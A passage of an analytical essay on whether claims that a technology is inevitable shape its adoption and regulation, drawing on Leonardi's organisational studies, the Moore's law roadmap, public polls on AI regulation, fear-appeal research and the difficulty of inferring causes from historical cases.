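Paul Leonardi and Michele Jackson studied public statements about the 2000 merger of two American telephone companies, US West and Qwest. Executives presented the merger, and later the dominance of Qwest's more aggressive culture, as something new network technology required. Leonardi and Jackson argued that this closed off discussion, because employees who might have disputed a business decision had little to say against a technical necessity. They studied only one merger, with no comparison case, so they could describe how executives used the claim but could not measure its effect.

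In a 2008 article, Leonardi argued that calling a technology unstoppable can make it so. A manager who does not know how a new system will turn out tells his staff that it is coming regardless. They stop looking for alternatives and rearrange their work around it, and the result seems to prove him right. The argument is plausible, but the article is mostly theory.

Leonardi's research at an American car company is a reason for caution, because managers' confidence in a new program got engineers to try it but could not make it faster. The managers promoted the program, which set up computer simulations of car crashes, by telling the engineers it would speed up their work. The engineers liked the idea, but those who tried the program found it slow and told one another so, and many stopped using it.

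### Moore's law as a timetable

The computer chip industry gives better evidence that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed from a handful of data points that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the forecast, now known as Moore's law, to a doubling every two years. By the 1990s, American chipmakers were publishing a "roadmap" that set out, up to fifteen years ahead, how small the parts of a chip should become and what equipment each generation would need.

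A shared timetable was valuable because no company could make a new generation of chips alone. Suppose a new chip needs ten new tools and materials, each from a different supplier, and each supplier has a 90% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all ten are ready is 35%. If a common date helps each supplier plan and raises its chance to 99%, the chance that all ten are ready rises to 90%.

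The roadmap also seems to have increased the pace. In the mid-1990s it assumed a new generation every three years. Every company could read it and tried to get there before the others, and for several years new generations arrived about every two years. Moore himself came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a firm that expected its rivals to stay on the curve had to stay on it too. (By Biggs's test it was not one, because the chipmakers knew that their own efforts kept the curve going.)

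Keeping to the timetable took more and more work. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Belief in the timetable could not overcome physical difficulties. Intel had planned to introduce its 10-nanometre process around 2016 but did not make the chips in large numbers until 2019. By then the industry had published the last of its international roadmaps.

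Almost everyone who used the roadmap wanted smaller chips. Moore's law is therefore good evidence that a forecast can coordinate willing people, but it provides little evidence about whether a forecast can make opponents give up. If talk of inevitability has made advanced AI more likely, it may have mainly influenced investors, engineers and chip suppliers, who put money and careers into what they expect to succeed, and influenced voters less.

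### What surveys about AI have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling AI inevitable makes people less willing to regulate it, though several have come close. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes one in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people different forecasts of when AI would transform the economy, from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Menon and Zhang did not test whether people thought anyone could prevent the transformation.

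Other experiments show that a short message can change support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's effect on the environment. The positive information lowered support for regulation, and the negative information raised it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support a complete stop to its development and use. Among those who did not read about such uses, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats still supported a ban, so many people do not consider stopping AI absurd. Psychologists have also started to study the rivalry claim. The University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026) lists a talk by Veitch and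 colleagues on perceived competition between groups and public consent to deregulating AI.

The missing experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could tell one random group that AI will arrive whatever governments decide, tell another that governments could still slow it, and ask both whether they support a particular law and whether they would write to their representative about it. With about 1,500 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. A null result would also be useful, because it would mean that critics of inevitability talk are wrong to worry about its effect on the public.

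Polls give a rough idea of what people now believe. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. In February, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 63% thought AI was moving too fast. Americans have heard for years that nobody can stop AI, and most still object to its speed. These claims may still have had some effect, since nobody knows what the figure would have been without them.

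In the same AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, so the public is less persuaded by the rivalry claim than Washington is.

Many people want AI to be controlled but don't expect it to happen. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Fox News polls in which 39% of voters in 2023 and 36% in 2026 were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. The three-point fall could easily be chance, but confidence was strikingly low in both years. This resembles the digital resignation that Turow and his colleagues found about personal data, though it could also be a fair judgement of Congress.

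Pollsters have mostly asked about control in ways that mix up different questions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults, reported by Futurism, 67% thought AI would have consequences beyond our control. They may have meant that machines would escape their operators, that governments could not restrain companies, or that nobody could foresee the results. People with this fear don't seem to have given up on regulation. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people who thought existing rules were too lax had a 59.8% chance of being strongly concerned that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% for those who thought the rules were about right. This is only a correlation, and the fear may have led people to want stricter rules or the other way round.

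Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* came closer to the right question when it asked readers whether it was too late to halt AI. Of the more than 1,700 who answered, 46% said development must stop now. But readers chose whether to respond, so the poll is weak evidence of what other people think.

### When alarm leads to action

A frightening message might make people give up, as a claim of inevitability might, or it might make them act, depending largely on whether they know what to do. In 1965 Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones published an experiment in which Yale students read about the dangers of tetanus. Some also received a map showing the campus health centre, a list of injection times and a request to plan a visit. About 28% of these students got the injection, compared with 3% of those who read only the warning. Making the warning more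 frightening did not increase the number who got the injection. But the plan seemed to achieve little among students in a comparison group who had read no warning.

The numbers in that experiment were small, but later research broadly supports its findings. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 127 articles, covering more than 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 of a standard deviation, and they worked better if they also told people they could do something about the danger. The team found no conditions in which fear backfired, which counts against the common view that alarm paralyses people.

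Most of those messages concerned health, where people can protect themselves by getting an injection or giving up smoking, but nobody can slow AI alone. Climate change is a closer comparison, and the results there are less encouraging. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 ways of influencing people, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Bleak facts about the climate made people about 12% more willing to share information on social media. But none of the 11 methods got people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced their effort.

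People also tend to underestimate how many others would join in. Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries about climate change, and 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight it. On average, they guessed only 43% of people in their country would. Similarly, an American who thinks AI is moving too fast may not know that most of the country agrees, and may keep quiet because he assumes nobody would support him.

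For AI, the most relevant research comes from the FrameWorks Institute, which advises campaigners on how to explain social issues. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023, as well as interviews and group discussions. Explaining how people choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results made participants less likely to think that AI needs no humans. In the institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), after people in interviews and discussions read that AI was a computer process without consciousness, they stopped talking about it as an outside force taking over society and began to describe it as something people could control.

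FrameWorks was mainly interested in bias, and none of this shows whether a stronger sense of control makes people do more. It could make them do less, since the message that AI is not conscious calmed people who had feared a takeover, and calmer people may see less need for a law. They may also have been wrong to feel reassured, because a system would not have to be conscious to escape its operators.

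People who know what they can do have been acting. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that developers cancelled a record number of American data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. Morgan Stanley's analysts called public opposition a "binding constraint" on building them. Developers may have cancelled some of those projects for other reasons. Residents who oppose a data centre know who decides, when the council meets and what a refusal would achieve, but most people who want AI to slow down don't know the equivalent for AI. When Kennedy warned the public about the spread of nuclear weapons, he likewise offered them a treaty.

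A large majority in a poll may have little effect on policy if people care more about other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that an issue's influence on policy depends partly on how high the public ranks it among the country's problems. A voter who tells a pollster that AI is developing too fast may still choose a candidate because of petrol prices.

### Why the historical cases cannot settle it

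Many times in history, somebody has called a technology uncontrollable and the government has then done little. It is hard to tell whether the claim caused the inaction, because the people who gain from a technology often make the claim and lobby at the same time, and the lobbying could be the cause.

Imagine 100 proposed laws. An industry lobbies against 50 of them, and lobbying defeats 80% of the laws it targets, while only 20% of the others fail. Somebody says that the technology is beyond control in 40 of the 50 cases with lobbying and in 10 of the 50 without it. Assume that this claim has no effect whatever. The results would still look like this:

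| | Laws proposed | Laws defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody made the claim | 50 | 34 |
| Nobody made the claim | 50 | 16 |

A historian who had not recorded the lobbying would find that laws failed more than twice as often when someone claimed the technology was unstoppable, and would probably conclude that the claim did much to cause the failures.

A similar problem arises because people are more likely to say that a law cannot work when it really can't, as with the American controls on exporting encryption. If the government then gives up, it is hard to know whether the claim or the facts behind it persuaded officials.

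The record is also skewed because people remember some claims and forget others. People quote Oppenheimer on the "technically sweet" bomb because the bomb worked, but few remember Vice-President Agnew's promise of supersonic airliners. Some wrong predictions survive because they are funny, like Clinton's remark about nailing Jell-O to the wall. Nobody has counted the warnings of unstoppable technologies that legislators heard and ignored. Famous claims are therefore a poor guide to how often such claims are right or influence anyone.

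A single case can still be informative if documents show when officials decided, what they said in private and how they reacted to new facts. The United States kept building missiles after it learned that the missile gap did not exist, so belief in the gap cannot have been the only reason.

A better test would compare legislators who face similar lobbying but have different reasons to believe the claim. Suppose a company tells legislators in ten American states that an AI law could never work, and one state passes it anyway. If the law plainly works, legislators elsewhere who had sincerely thought it unworkable should become more willing to vote for it, while those who had used the claim as an excuse should find another objection. The comparison would be imperfect because the company might also change its lobbying after losing once.

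Random assignment would deal with that problem, and researchers have already used it with politicians. In an experiment published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes on time. Those mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group of legislators evidence on how well AI laws have worked elsewhere, then compare how the two halves vote. The effect would probably be smaller than in Brazil, because industry spends millions of dollars lobbying against AI laws and no industry does that against reminder letters.
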